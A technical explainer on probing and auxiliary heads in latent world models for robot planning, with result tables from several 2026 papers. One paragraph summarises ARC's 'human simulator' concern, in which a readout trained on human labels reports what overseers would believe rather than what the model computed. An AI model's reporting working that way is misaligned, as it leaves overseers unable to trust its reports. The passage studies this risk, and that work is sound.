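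The two heads in PSG-JEPA are split in a similar way. One uses a single latent to predict the robot's state, including its joint angles and gripper position, which Yan and colleagues call static grounding. The other, for what they call transition grounding, uses two latents that are one, two or three model steps apart to predict how much the joint angles changed between them. Yan and colleagues chose to predict this change instead of the actions because different sequences of actions can produce the same change.

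They then froze the encoder and trained a small planning network on it for five epochs. The network takes the current and goal latents and outputs an action. It doesn't use the predictor, so its results concern only the encoder. In a separate test, they trained policies for ten other manipulation tasks and let the encoder continue learning.

| Heads during training | Linear probe for robot state (correlation) | Planning success on Cube | Policy success |
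|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Static only | 0.93 | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Transition only | 0.69 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Both | 0.94 | 95.0% | 85.3% |

The static head made the robot's state much easier to read but barely affected planning. The transition head raised planning success by more than 12 points, though it hardly changed the state probe's score, so choosing between the two heads by that score would have meant picking the worse one for this planner.

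Predicting joint changes over several intervals helped only slightly. Training only on changes between neighbouring latents gave 93.5% planning success, and training only on the longest interval gave 93.7%. Policy results varied more between seeds, and the partial versions differed by no more than that variation.

The planner on the ordinary model reached only 89.7% even after 100 epochs, so more planner training doesn't explain the gain. But the result may not extend to other planners. This one chooses an action by comparing two latents, which closely resembles the transition head's task, so the head may have trained the encoder in a way that suits this planner. The policy tests provide broader evidence. On a real two-armed robot, average success across three tasks rose from 60.0% to 79.3%, with 50 trials per task.

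The best head may also depend on whether agents use the latents to plan or to learn a policy. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that training an image decoder with the world model helped agents learn policies, whereas LeWorldModel had planned better without one. The paper suggests that planning benefits from a compact latent, while learning a policy may need more detail about the scene.

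### Why probe scores can miss a planning gain

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, distinguished what a latent contains from how well it ranks plans. They trained versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T for one epoch with different heads. An action head predicted the action between two neighbouring latents. A goal-action head predicted the next action in a demonstration from the current latent and a later one that served as the goal. Planning used neither head and relied on the usual distance to the goal latent.

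After training, they fitted new linear probes to the frozen latents. The probe scores below are R², the share of variance the probe explains. To measure how well latent distance ranks action sequences, they used 64 random sequences for each of 30 start-goal pairs and calculated the rank correlation between the latent distance to the goal and the real distance after carrying out the actions.

| Heads | State probe | Action probe | Goal-action probe | Rank correlation | Success |
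|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| Action | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| Action and goal-action | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

The probe scores moved by no more than 0.03, while success ranged over 43 points. (A fourth model, whose reward and value labels were faulty, had similar probe scores and 71.3% success.)

Suppose, for example, that a latent contains two numbers, the ball's position and the robot arm's position, both in centimetres. Plan A leaves the ball 1 cm from its goal and the arm 3 cm from its position in the goal picture. Plan B leaves the ball 4 cm away and the arm 1 cm away. The squared distances are 1² + 3² = 10 for A and 4² + 1² = 17 for B, so the planner picks A, which leaves the ball closer to its goal.

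Now suppose another encoder divides the ball's position by 10. A linear probe can undo this by multiplying by 10, so its score doesn't change. But the squared distances become 0.1² + 3² = 9.01 for A and 0.4² + 1² = 1.16 for B, so the planner now picks B. A head can improve planning by changing the scale of information that a probe could already read.

Wang and colleagues also derive when the latent distance is certain to rank two plans correctly. Let c be the real distance from the goal at the end of a plan, and d the distance between the predicted latent and the goal latent. Suppose the encoder multiplies real distances by a factor between μ and L, and the predicted latent is at most ε from the latent of the real outcome. Then

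μc − ε ≤ d ≤ Lc + ε

A plan with real distance c₁ is certain to rank ahead of one with a larger distance c₂ if the highest possible d for the first is below the lowest possible d for the second, which requires μc₂ > Lc₁ + 2ε. If μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, a plan that ends 2 cm from the goal is certain to rank ahead of any plan that ends more than 5 cm away, but it could rank behind one that ends 4 cm away.

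The guarantee becomes less useful as the planner narrows its search, because the remaining plans have similar outcomes. Wang and colleagues found rank correlations near zero among the best candidates at the end of the search, with or without heads. The correlation over random plans also doesn't fully explain success. Adding the goal-action head raised success from 64.0% to 92.7% without improving that correlation. In Hara and Suzuki's stack experiment, the hand-only head made the demonstrated plan much more likely to rank among the top five candidates but didn't improve overall success.

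Probe scores are more useful for detecting missing information than for choosing between models that already have it. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a probe could not find the controlled ball, which pointed to a serious problem, but a score of 0.90 for the state in Push-T was compatible with both 49% and 93% success. The choice of probe also matters. *ATM* reports that planning success correlates much more closely with how well probes recover actions from pairs of real latents than with prediction loss. In Wang and colleagues' results, the action probe's score rose with success, but by far too little to suggest a 43-point gain.

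Most of that gain also disappeared with longer training. After ten epochs, the model with both heads reached 98.7% on Push-T, against 96% for LeWorldModel in the paper's comparison with published baselines, so the heads mainly let the model learn this task sooner. Wang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so part of the gap after one epoch could be chance. On the other three tasks, the differences after ten epochs were 1.3, 6.7 and 9.0 points.

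### Testing whether extra training is enough

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with matched controls in *Predictive but Not Plannable*. Their head takes two latents and a number of steps, and predicts whether the robot can get from one situation to the other within that many steps. The distance between latents can be misleading, since two places on opposite sides of a wall may be close in latent space but take many steps to connect. They also trained the predictor on multi-step rollouts, which changes the world model's own loss and doesn't require a head.

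The table compares these changes when the planner ignores the head's output and uses only the distance between latents. The data and amount of training were the same in every row. In both tasks, the agent has to find its way around walls.

| Change to training | Two Room | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| None (matched control) | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Rollouts of several steps | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Head | 92.4% | 60.0% |
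| Both | 93.2% | 74.8% |

Extra training explains very little of the improvement on Wall, since continuing to train the original model raised success only from 50.4% to 52.8%. The head on its own added 7.2 points, less than half the 16.8 added by longer rollouts. When the planner also used the head's output, success rose to 83.6%. On Two Room, the head produced nearly all of the gain. On Push-T, where the control already reached 91.2%, the full method scored 90.8%.

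Reports of improved planning are hard to interpret without a matched control, particularly when the ordinary model is still improving.

A head is most likely to help when the ordinary latent omits something that affects success, or when data, training time or model size is limited. Its targets should cover everything in the success criterion, because improving one part can make another worse. If a probe can already recover all of these quantities, a head may still improve how the latent ranks plans, but only planning trials can show that. The fairest comparison would train the models with and without the head until they stop improving, with several seeds each. These gains don't show that a head's outputs match the model's forecasts, because most of the heads were removed before planning began. Safety heads, by contrast, remain in use, and their outputs help decide which actions a robot may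 take.

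## What can be read from a frozen world model?

Probes of frozen world models usually recover objects' positions accurately and their speeds somewhat less accurately. A probe leaves the model unchanged, but its output can still be wrong. The probe may be too simple to decode the latent, it may rely on a feature that only correlates with the right answer, or the model may have been trained further since the probe was fitted.

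### Fitting a probe

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* gives a full example of the procedure. It covers LeWorldModel, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, an agent whose world model learns from rewards without reconstructing pictures. The three simulated tasks are simple. In one of them, CartPole, a cart moves along a rail to swing a pole upright and balance it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the world model.
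2. Record new episodes, and save the latent at every step together with the true positions and speeds from the simulator. The paper uses 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task, with random actions that reach a wide range of situations.
3. Divide the data by episode, with 80% of the episodes for fitting and 20% for testing.
4. Fit a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe to each quantity. The nonlinear probes have two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units.
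5. Fit a control probe to shuffled targets, and compare its error on the test episodes with the errors of the real probes.

Dividing by episode matters because consecutive pictures are nearly identical. If engineers divided individual steps at random, most test latents would have a near-copy among the latents used for fitting, and a probe could score well by memorising those copies. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026), which probes models of a robot arm moving a cube, also sets aside a third group of episodes for validation, so that researchers can adjust the probe without using the test episodes.

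Shuffling gives each situation a target from some other moment. The inputs then contain no information about the targets, so the control can do little better than predict the average. In this paper the control reads the true simulator state instead of a latent, which gives every model the same baseline. The reported error is

ε = 100 × (mean error of the probe) / (mean error of the control)

If the probe misjudges the pole's angle by 2 degrees on average and the control by 40, ε is 5%.

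The nonlinear probes had errors of 0–7% for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for speeds. Speed is harder because a single picture doesn't show it. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel had speed errors of 10–11% with three pictures at a time. With one picture, the error rose to about 130%, which is worse than the control. When the encoder also received the true speeds, the same kind of probe had an error below 2%, so the failure with one picture came from missing information rather than a weak probe.

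A probe's score also depends on how many latents it reads. LeWorldModel encodes pictures one at a time, so the paper adds a probe for it that reads three latents in a row. This probe can estimate speed by comparing positions, so a good score means that the sequence contains the speed, but not necessarily that any single latent does.

A different control tests whether the probe is too powerful. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) applies it to language models by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model never learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity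 of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. A probe that scores 92% and 50% is less accurate but provides better evidence, because its selectivity is 42 points. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as nonlinear ones and were more selective.

These scores all measure the encoder, not the predictor. In another experiment in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, the planner used the CartPole simulator itself as its model, with random errors added to the predictions. Probes of the observations scored perfectly at every level of error, while the planner's reward fell.

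### What H-JEPA leaves out

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out what a stack of world models discards. The lowest level is LeWorldModel. Each higher level computes its latent from the one below and predicts twice as far ahead in each step. They trained all the levels together, froze them, encoded every frame of a held-out dataset and fitted nonlinear probes at each level. They divided each probe's squared error by the variance of its target, so 0 means perfect recovery and 1 is the error of always guessing the average.

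In the AntMaze task, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. Probes recovered the robot's position accurately at every level. They recovered the state of its body, such as joint angles and speeds, less accurately at higher levels, even though the lowest level receives this information directly as input. In a second task, the agent shares four rooms with a distracting dot that moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. The dot's position also became harder to recover at higher levels, while the agent's did not.

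Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the prediction loss, which favours leaving out what the predictor can't forecast. A longer-range forecast is more likely to include a jump. They compared the first two levels in six environments. In three of them, the fastest-changing part of the scene varied 3.1 to 12.7 times as fast as the slowest, and the second level lost information about the fast part. In the other three, including videos of real robots, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and the second level lost little. A fast motion can still be easy to predict, though, if it repeats regularly.

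Each higher latent depends on a single latent from the level below, so it can't contain more about the scene than that latent does. A worse score at a higher level means the encoder either dropped the information or stored it in a form that is harder for this probe to read, but the scores don't show which.

A poor probe score isn't necessarily a fault in the model. On AntMaze, planning with three levels raised success from 18% to 73%, and the highest level needed little more than the robot's position. But an engineer would have to probe the lowest level to find out whether the robot was about to fall.

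### Drawing pictures from a latent

Each of these probes recovers only the quantity it was fitted to, so engineers must know in advance what to look for. A detached decoder renders the whole scene, which can reveal something nobody thought to probe.

Hauri and Zenke used detached decoders to view the latents of two models that were not trained to reconstruct images. One was Dreamer-CDP, which replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a loss for predicting features of the next image. The other was a version trained with neither loss. On Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2%, about level with Dreamer's 14.5%, while the version with neither loss scored 3.2%.

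Decoded pictures can mislead, because a decoder fills in whatever the latent doesn't specify. Suppose a white block stands on the left in 90% of scenes and on the right in the rest, and the latent contains nothing about its position. A decoder that minimises squared error will draw each pixel at its average brightness, so every picture will show a block at 90% brightness on the left and a faint one at 10% on the right. Most people would conclude that the latent stores the block's position. Decoding scenes with the block on the right would reveal the mistake, because the bright block would still appear on the left.

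The decoder can also leave out something the latent contains. A ball 4 pixels wide and 4 high covers only 0.4% of a 64-by-64-pixel picture. Omitting it barely raises the average error, so a small decoder may never learn to draw it, but a probe fitted to the ball's position could still find it. Zhang and colleagues use decoded pictures only as illustrations and take their measurements with probes.

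### Shifting hidden states in IRIS and DIAMOND

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang froze both models, collected 10,000 frames per game and fitted linear and small nonlinear probes to every layer.

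The table gives R² for linear probes on Breakout, using each model's best layer. A negative value means the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
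| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The perfect values for the paddle and the score reveal little about what the models learned, because a linear probe can read both directly from the pixels. The ball is more informative because its position is also in the pixels, but a linear probe can't extract it, so both models had converted it into a more readable form. In IRIS, most of that conversion happened before any prediction. The image compressor already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised it only to 0.85.

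In Pong, where the scene is simpler, both models gave an R² of at least 0.97 for the ball. The paper reports five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping all frames from an episode in the same fold, so near-identical frames in both training and test data may have raised some of the scores.

Zhang then tested whether the predictions depend on what the probes read. Together, the weights of a linear probe define a direction, ŵ, in the space of hidden states. Zhang shifted the hidden state h in the middle of the IRIS transformer along this direction,

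h′ = h + α·ŵ

and measured how much the predicted probabilities of the next symbols changed. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 between the size of the shift and the KL divergence for the ball's position and the paddle's. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

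The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random direction might have given the same result, and the paper doesn't report one for comparison. KL divergence is at its minimum when the shift is zero, so for small shifts it grows roughly with the square of the shift in almost any direction. If it grew exactly with the square, its correlation with evenly spaced shifts starting from zero would also be about 0.97.

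The size of the change is more informative. At α = 40, shifting the hidden state along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting it along the ball's (0.033 against 0.002). This suggests the predictions are more sensitive to shifts along the paddle's direction at that layer. A stronger test would shift the hidden state by the amount that corresponds to moving the ball five pixels to the right, then check whether the ball appears there in the next predicted picture.

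Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran a test closer to this on a language model, Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt paired several names with words, and the model had to recall the word for one name. For 271 prompts that the model had answered wrongly, shifting its hidden state towards the correct word corrected 241 answers. Shifting it towards the word decoded by a probe corrected 174. Random shifts of the same size corrected 21, so most of the effect depended on the direction of the shift.

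### Questions with and without a stop-gradient

An earlier paper, *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020), compared a probe with a joint head on the same questions. The researchers trained agents to explore a simulated room containing objects of 50 shapes and 10 colours, and rewarded them for each object they visited. A separate network then received the agent's internal state and an English question, such as "What shape is the red object?", and had to give a one-word answer at the end of the episode. By then the object was often out of view, so the answer had to come from the agent's memory.

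Das and colleagues normally placed a stop-gradient between the agent and the question-answering network. They tested the network on an agent with no predictive loss and on two agents that also learned to predict the future. One of these, SimCore, learned to generate future pictures, and the other learned to tell real future observations from unrelated ones. All three agents visited the objects, but only SimCore's state gave much better answers than a network that saw only the question. Overall accuracy was 60% for SimCore, 31% and 32% for the other agents, and 29% for the question-only network.

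They also trained an agent without the stop-gradient, so that errors on the questions shaped its internal state. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Question alone | SimCore with stop-gradient | No stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 29 | 60 | 63 |
| Shape of an object | 4 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of an object | 10 | 81 | 81 |
| Whether an object is present | 63 | 72 | 60 |
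| Number of objects of one colour | 24 | 57 | 57 |
| Shape of an object near another | 4 | 30 | 41 |
| Colour of an object near another | 9 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the stop-gradient raised accuracy most for shapes, by 24 points. It made no difference for colours, and accuracy on whether an object was present fell by 12 points. Das and colleagues suggest that the different questions and the exploration task may have competed during training. The overall gain of 3 points is about the size of the variation between runs, so for most of these questions, predicting future pictures had already put much of the answer into the agent's state.

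Adding layers to the question-answering network improved SimCore's accuracy up to a depth of 12, so the smaller networks had missed some of the information. No network size worked for the agent trained without a predictive loss. To check for memorisation, the researchers withheld some combinations of colour and shape during fitting, so that the network saw blue objects and tables, for example, but never a blue table. It still answered questions about the withheld combinations well above chance, though less accurately than questions about combinations it had seen.

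Later comparisons have mostly measured agent performance, with mixed results. When Hauri and Zenke blocked the gradients of Dreamer-CDP's reward head, the Crafter score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a robot policy, which chooses actions directly and isn't a world model. Their head predicted where the gripper would next touch something. The policy succeeded in 93.1% of trials without the head and in 85.5% when the head's gradients reached the main network. Success rose to 96.2% when they used a stop-gradient and passed the head's features to the part that chooses actions.

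The difference may come from what each network had learned beforehand. Dreamer-CDP learns from scratch, so reward gradients can add information that its other losses leave out. The robot policy starts from a network pretrained on a vast number of images and texts, and An and colleagues argue that the head's gradients damaged that network's ability to interpret instructions. Neither experiment measured whether the head's own answers became more accurate, which was the comparison Das and colleagues made.

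### How a probe can misreport an unchanged model

A probe can miss information that is fully present in the latent. Suppose a block stands on the left (s = −1) or the right (s = 1) equally often, and the latent contains the two numbers r and r·s, where r is randomly −1 or 1. Multiplying them gives s, because r² = 1. But neither number is correlated with s, so a linear probe, which predicts s from a weighted sum of them, does no better than guessing. Something similar happened in one of DIAMOND's later layers, where Zhang measured an R² of −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one.

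A successful linear probe can also mislead. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a large enough random nonlinear transformation of the input makes almost any smoothly varying quantity readable by a linear probe, even though the quantity may account for very little of the variation in the latent. The paper recommends also predicting the latent from the quantity and checking whether the probe still works under different conditions. In a simulation, a network trained to output certain quantities organised its latent around them only when training also penalised its readout. Its outputs were just as accurate without the penalty, so a joint head's accuracy alone does not show how the latent is organised.

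A probe can also predict its target from a feature that tends to occur with it, like the readout that predicted collisions from the block's corner. Shuffling the targets breaks their link to the corner as well as to the collision, so the probe still easily beats the control and the error goes unnoticed. In one of Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, a text described what several boxes contained and then how the contents changed. Probes recovered the original contents with 54–87% accuracy, but the current contents with only 0–29%. If the contents had seldom changed, the same probes would have appeared to track them well.

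One remedy is to test the probe on cases where the two features don't occur together, such as a block in the usual corner and a ball that stops short. Another is conditional probing, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes as a way to control for correlated features. Engineers could fit one probe to the block's corner alone and another to both the corner and the latent. If the accuracies were 90% and 92%, the latent would add only 2 percentage points.

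Even a probe that reads the right information may not report the model's own answer. At the end of Pythia-1.4B's training, a probe found the correct word in 95% of the trials that the model got wrong. Guessing among the listed words would have been right about 17% of the time.

The problem is harder when people supply the labels, because a readout can learn to output what they would conclude instead of what the model has computed. Christiano and colleagues, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), call the first kind of readout a human simulator and the second a direct translator. In their example of the diamond and the security camera, error-free labels fit both readouts. If the labellers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. Freezing the predictor doesn't help, because it doesn't change the labels.

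Finally, a probe can become outdated when engineers continue training the model. Suppose a probe reads the ball's position from the first number in the latent, and further training swaps the first two numbers. The latent contains as much information as before, but the probe now reads the wrong number. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured this effect in a language model that was learning to write code. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while probes refitted during it fell only to 79.2%. Refitting avoided about half of the loss. The rest may reflect information that the model had lost or stored in a less readable form. Agents such as Dreamer keep training their world models as they gather experience, so their probes need regular refitting or have to train alongside the model behind a stop-gradient.

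## Does a probe fitted on real observations work on imagined futures?

A probe fitted on the latents of real pictures can also read predicted latents, but only if the predictor represents situations the same way as the encoder. Otherwise, the probe may misread a correct forecast.

People mostly want to inspect predicted latents, because a collision warning is useful only before the robot acts. But labels such as the ball's position describe real pictures. Engineers can therefore either

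- fit the probe on latents of real pictures and then apply it to predicted latents, or
- run the predictor on recorded actions and fit the probe on the predicted latents, using what really happened as the labels.

Weather forecasters face the same choice. The perfect prognostic method, defined in the Glossary of Meteorology's *Perfect prognostic*, fits a statistical relationship between observed variables, then applies it to a model's forecasts as if they were perfect. Marzban, Kalnay and Sandgathe, in *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*, compare it with model output statistics (MOS), which fits the relationship on the forecasts themselves. If a model's temperatures are always 2 degrees too low, MOS adds 2 degrees. This correction is useful for predicting tomorrow's weather, but it hides the error from anyone who wants to know what the model predicted.

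### How predicted latents differ from real ones

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned world model. The paper plotted two paths from the same starting situation, one of the encoder's latents for the real observations and one of the latents that the predictor computed on its own. The paths ran through separate regions of the latent space because no term in MuZero's loss required them to match. LeWorldModel's main loss does penalise such a mismatch, but small differences can still build up over a rollout.

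Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *The JEPA Predictor*, found a similar problem with still images. They used the predictors of I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, which fill in latents for hidden parts of a picture. In pilot tests, the accuracy of a probe fitted on complete pictures fell to near chance when about half of the latents came from the predictor. Probes refitted on the completed latents did much better. With 56% of each picture hidden, they sorted pictures into nine categories with about 97% accuracy for V-JEPA 2, compared with 91% for probes that used only the visible parts. So the predicted latents contained useful information that the original probe couldn't read. But these predictors don't forecast the effects of actions, and the paper gives no exact figures for the pilot tests.

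The mismatch can also change during a rollout. One model in *UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and was trained to match real latents five steps ahead. A linear probe's R² was 0.41 lower on predicted latents than on real ones after one step and 0.68 lower after three, but only 0.01 lower after five. Each step starts from the previous predicted latent, with no new observations, so the information the probe recovered at step 5 must already have been present at step 3. Testing only step 3 would have wrongly suggested that the model had lost track of the scene.

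### Cheung and He's protocol

Cheung and He measure how much of a probe's error appears only when it reads a prediction. They call their readout a decoder, but it outputs positions and angles instead of pictures. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the world model and fit a small nonlinear probe, D, on latents of real pictures, using the simulator's true state as the target.
2. Freeze D.
3. On separate test episodes, apply D to the latent of the real next picture and measure the error, E_repr.
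4. Apply D to the predicted latent for the same moment, given the recorded action, and measure the error, E_pred.
5. Subtract one from the other to get E_excess.

In symbols,

E_repr = d(D(zₜ₊₁), sₜ₊₁)

E_pred = d(D(ẑₜ₊₁), sₜ₊₁)

E_excess = E_pred − E_repr

where s is the true state. The function d takes the squared error for each quantity, divides it by that quantity's variance, and averages the results.

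Suppose the ball's position has a variance of 100 cm² and its true position is 50 cm. D estimates 51 cm from the real latent and 54 cm from the predicted one. E_repr is then 1²/100 = 0.01 and E_pred is 4²/100 = 0.16, so E_excess is 0.15, meaning that most of the error appears only when D is applied to the predicted latent.

A perfect predictor would output the real next latent, so E_excess would be zero however poor D was. But an excess of zero doesn't prove that the predictor is perfect. If the true value is 50 cm, and D reads 51 cm from the real latent and 49 cm from the predicted one, both errors are 0.01 and the excess is zero. Comparing the two readings directly would reveal the 2 cm difference.

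The method has little power when D reads even real latents poorly. The table shows the errors for the released LeWorldModel models, before any further training.

| Task | E_repr | E_pred | E_excess as a share of E_pred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Room | 0.00003 | 0.0102 | 99.7% |
| Push-T | 0.0026 | 0.0033 | 22% |
| Cube | 0.2442 | 0.2449 | 0.3% |

On Cube, nearly all of the error was already present when D read real latents. Cheung and He also report that the Cube predictor had a skill score of −0.74, which means it did worse than assuming that everything keeps its current velocity. D's error on real latents is enough to explain this score. Skill is normally 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's, so the constant-velocity error must be about 0.14. A perfect predictor read through D would have an error of 0.244 and a skill score of −0.73.

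The same comparison helps interpret decoded pictures. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), the rotation of the Push-T block was blurry in decoded pictures of both real and imagined frames, so the blur doesn't indicate a bad prediction. *LePlanner* (2026) tests its decoders on real frames first. The Two Room decoder was almost perfect, but the Push-T decoder was only 3.7 times better than always producing the average picture, so the paper doesn't treat blur on Push-T as evidence about the model. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), the decoder couldn't reconstruct the ball in Breakout even from the latents of real observations.

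### Is the probe extrapolating?

D is fitted only on real latents, so a large E_excess could mean that the forecast is wrong or that D is inaccurate on predicted latents. Cheung and He check this with latent drift, the distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖ between the predicted latent and the real one, which doesn't involve D. Across 15 versions of the Push-T model, average drift correlated with average E_excess at 0.85. Their conclusions about planning also held when they used drift instead of D.

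This makes it unlikely that their conclusions depend on a quirk of D, but it doesn't rule out misreading. If the predictor added the same harmless offset to every latent, training that shrank the offset would reduce both drift and E_excess without changing any forecast. The V-JEPA 2 predictions show that predicted latents can be far from the real ones and still be informative. Drift is also a poor guide to individual forecasts. For single steps on Push-T, its correlation with E_excess was only 0.01, so engineers can't use a small drift to certify a particular reading.

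*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) provides evidence that the readout contributes to the error. Shah and Shrestha trained two versions of a model of a chaotic physical system. The first version's decoder learned only from latents at most one step away from a real observation, while the second's also learned from long rollouts. They measured drift on a scale where 1 is the average distance between unrelated states. At a drift of 0.3, the decoded error was 0.38 for the first version and 0.28 for the second. The added loss on rollouts also trained the encoder and predictor, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

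### A state head compared with extra training

Cheung and He used their protocol to test whether a joint head improves predictions. They trained released LeWorldModel models for five more epochs, either with a head that predicted the physical state or with the ordinary loss alone. The table shows the changes from the released models.

| Task | E_pred, with head | E_pred, ordinary training | Planning success, with head | Planning success, ordinary training |
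|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | −42.2% | −39.7% | +3.6 points | +4.9 points |
| Two Room | −91.8% | −93.1% | −0.4 points | −0.7 points |
| Cube | −1.0% | −0.3% | +2.0 points | +1.1 points |

Without the matched control, the head would have appeared to remove more than 90% of the error on Two Room. On Push-T, planning success was 1.3 points higher with ordinary training than with the head, with a 95% interval from 4.2 points higher to 1.8 points lower.

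Even the head's small advantage in E_pred on Push-T may not reflect better prediction. E_excess fell by 57.0% with the head and 61.5% without it, so the advantage came from real latents that were easier for D to read. This is expected, because Cheung and He trained the head and D to output the same quantities.

Lower prediction error also stopped helping the planner after the first epoch. During ordinary training on Push-T, the first epoch cut E_pred by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the remaining error by 11%, but success rose only to 94.7%. The planner still had room to improve from starting positions that were rare in the training data, but success there rose from 80% to 89% after one epoch and ended at 87.5%.

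Small planning differences are hard to detect in these tests. When Cheung and He evaluated the released models with different planning seeds, success ranged from 84% to 96% on Push-T and from 58% to 84% on Cube. They also used only three training seeds. Their fine-tuning was short and started from models that had already learned the tasks, and the head's loss reached only the encoder. The result therefore doesn't contradict the large gains that Zhu and colleagues found when they trained with a head from the start and applied its loss to predicted latents too.

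### Separate probes for real and predicted transitions

*ATM* fits one probe on real transitions and another on predicted ones, then tests each probe on both kinds. Each probe estimates the action from the current latent, the next latent and the difference between them. The next latent comes from the encoder in a real transition and from the predictor in a predicted one.

Recovering the action from a predicted transition can be misleadingly easy, because the predictor receives the action as an input. The predictor could copy the strength of a push into an unused part of the latent without predicting where the ball will go. A probe fitted on predicted transitions would then recover the strength accurately from them but fail on real transitions, where that part of the latent encodes something else.

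*ATM* trains versions of LeWorldModel with joint heads that recover actions from real transitions, predicted transitions or both. It then discards the heads and fits new probes on the frozen models. Each error in the table comes from a probe fitted and tested on the same kind of transition.

| Heads trained on | Two Room error, real / predicted | Two Room success | Cube error, real / predicted | Cube success |
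|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 0.80 / 0.80 | 87% | 0.37 / 0.37 | 74% |
| Real transitions | 0.80 / 0.79 | 92% | 0.16 / 0.15 | 84% |
| Predicted transitions | 0.79 / 0.08 | 94% | 0.34 / 0.11 | 78% |
| Both | 0.79 / 0.01 | 92% | 0.15 / 0.09 | 84% |

On Two Room, the head for predicted transitions reduced the error on those transitions from 0.80 to 0.08 when the probe was refitted on them. A probe fitted on real transitions still had an error of about 0.79 on the same predicted transitions, so it would have shown almost no change in the model.

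*ATM* attributes such gaps to an action code that exists only in the predictions. The paper's summary scores imply that this is right for Two Room, where the probe fitted on predicted transitions had an error of about 1.0 on real ones, compared with 0.79 for a probe fitted on real transitions. On Cube, the corresponding errors were about 0.33 and 0.34. Since the two probes did about equally well on real transitions, the gap on Cube arose mainly because real transitions contained less information about the action than predicted ones.

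The extra code didn't prevent good planning, since the model with the head for predicted transitions had the highest success rate on Two Room. But *ATM* gives one success rate per model with no measure of spread, and most of the differences are smaller than the variation Cheung and He found between planning seeds. In a larger set of Cube models, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how well probes recovered actions from real transitions. Adding a penalty for poor transfer to predicted transitions raised the correlation only to 0.82. Measuring transfer therefore adds little when choosing a model, though it matters a great deal when interpreting a probe.

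### What each choice hides

A probe refitted on predicted latents can learn to correct the predictor's errors. Suppose the ball's final position has a variance of 100 cm², and the predictor adds an independent error with a variance of 25 cm². A faithful readout would report the predicted position, with a mean squared error of 25. A linear probe fitted to the true positions can do better by multiplying each predicted deviation from the average by

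100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

which reduces the mean squared error to 20. If the model predicts that the ball will stop 10 cm beyond the average position, this probe reports 8 cm. The report is more accurate on average but less faithful, and the planner still uses the latent that represents 10 cm.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added a second level to LeWorldModel that predicts intermediate goals for the planner. They trained a picture decoder first on real latents, then also on predicted ones, with the real future picture as the target for both. Its mean squared pixel error was 0.0040 on real latents and 0.0097 on predicted ones, and they concluded that the predicted latents "remain highly decodable". This is good evidence that the predicted latents contain information about the future scene, but weaker evidence that the model predicts the scene in the decoded picture,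 because the decoder was trained to draw what really happened even when the prediction was wrong.

Refitting the probe on predicted latents makes sense for measuring what information the predictions contain. *VJEPA* (2026) fits linear probes directly on predicted latents for this purpose, because the model learns to produce those latents.

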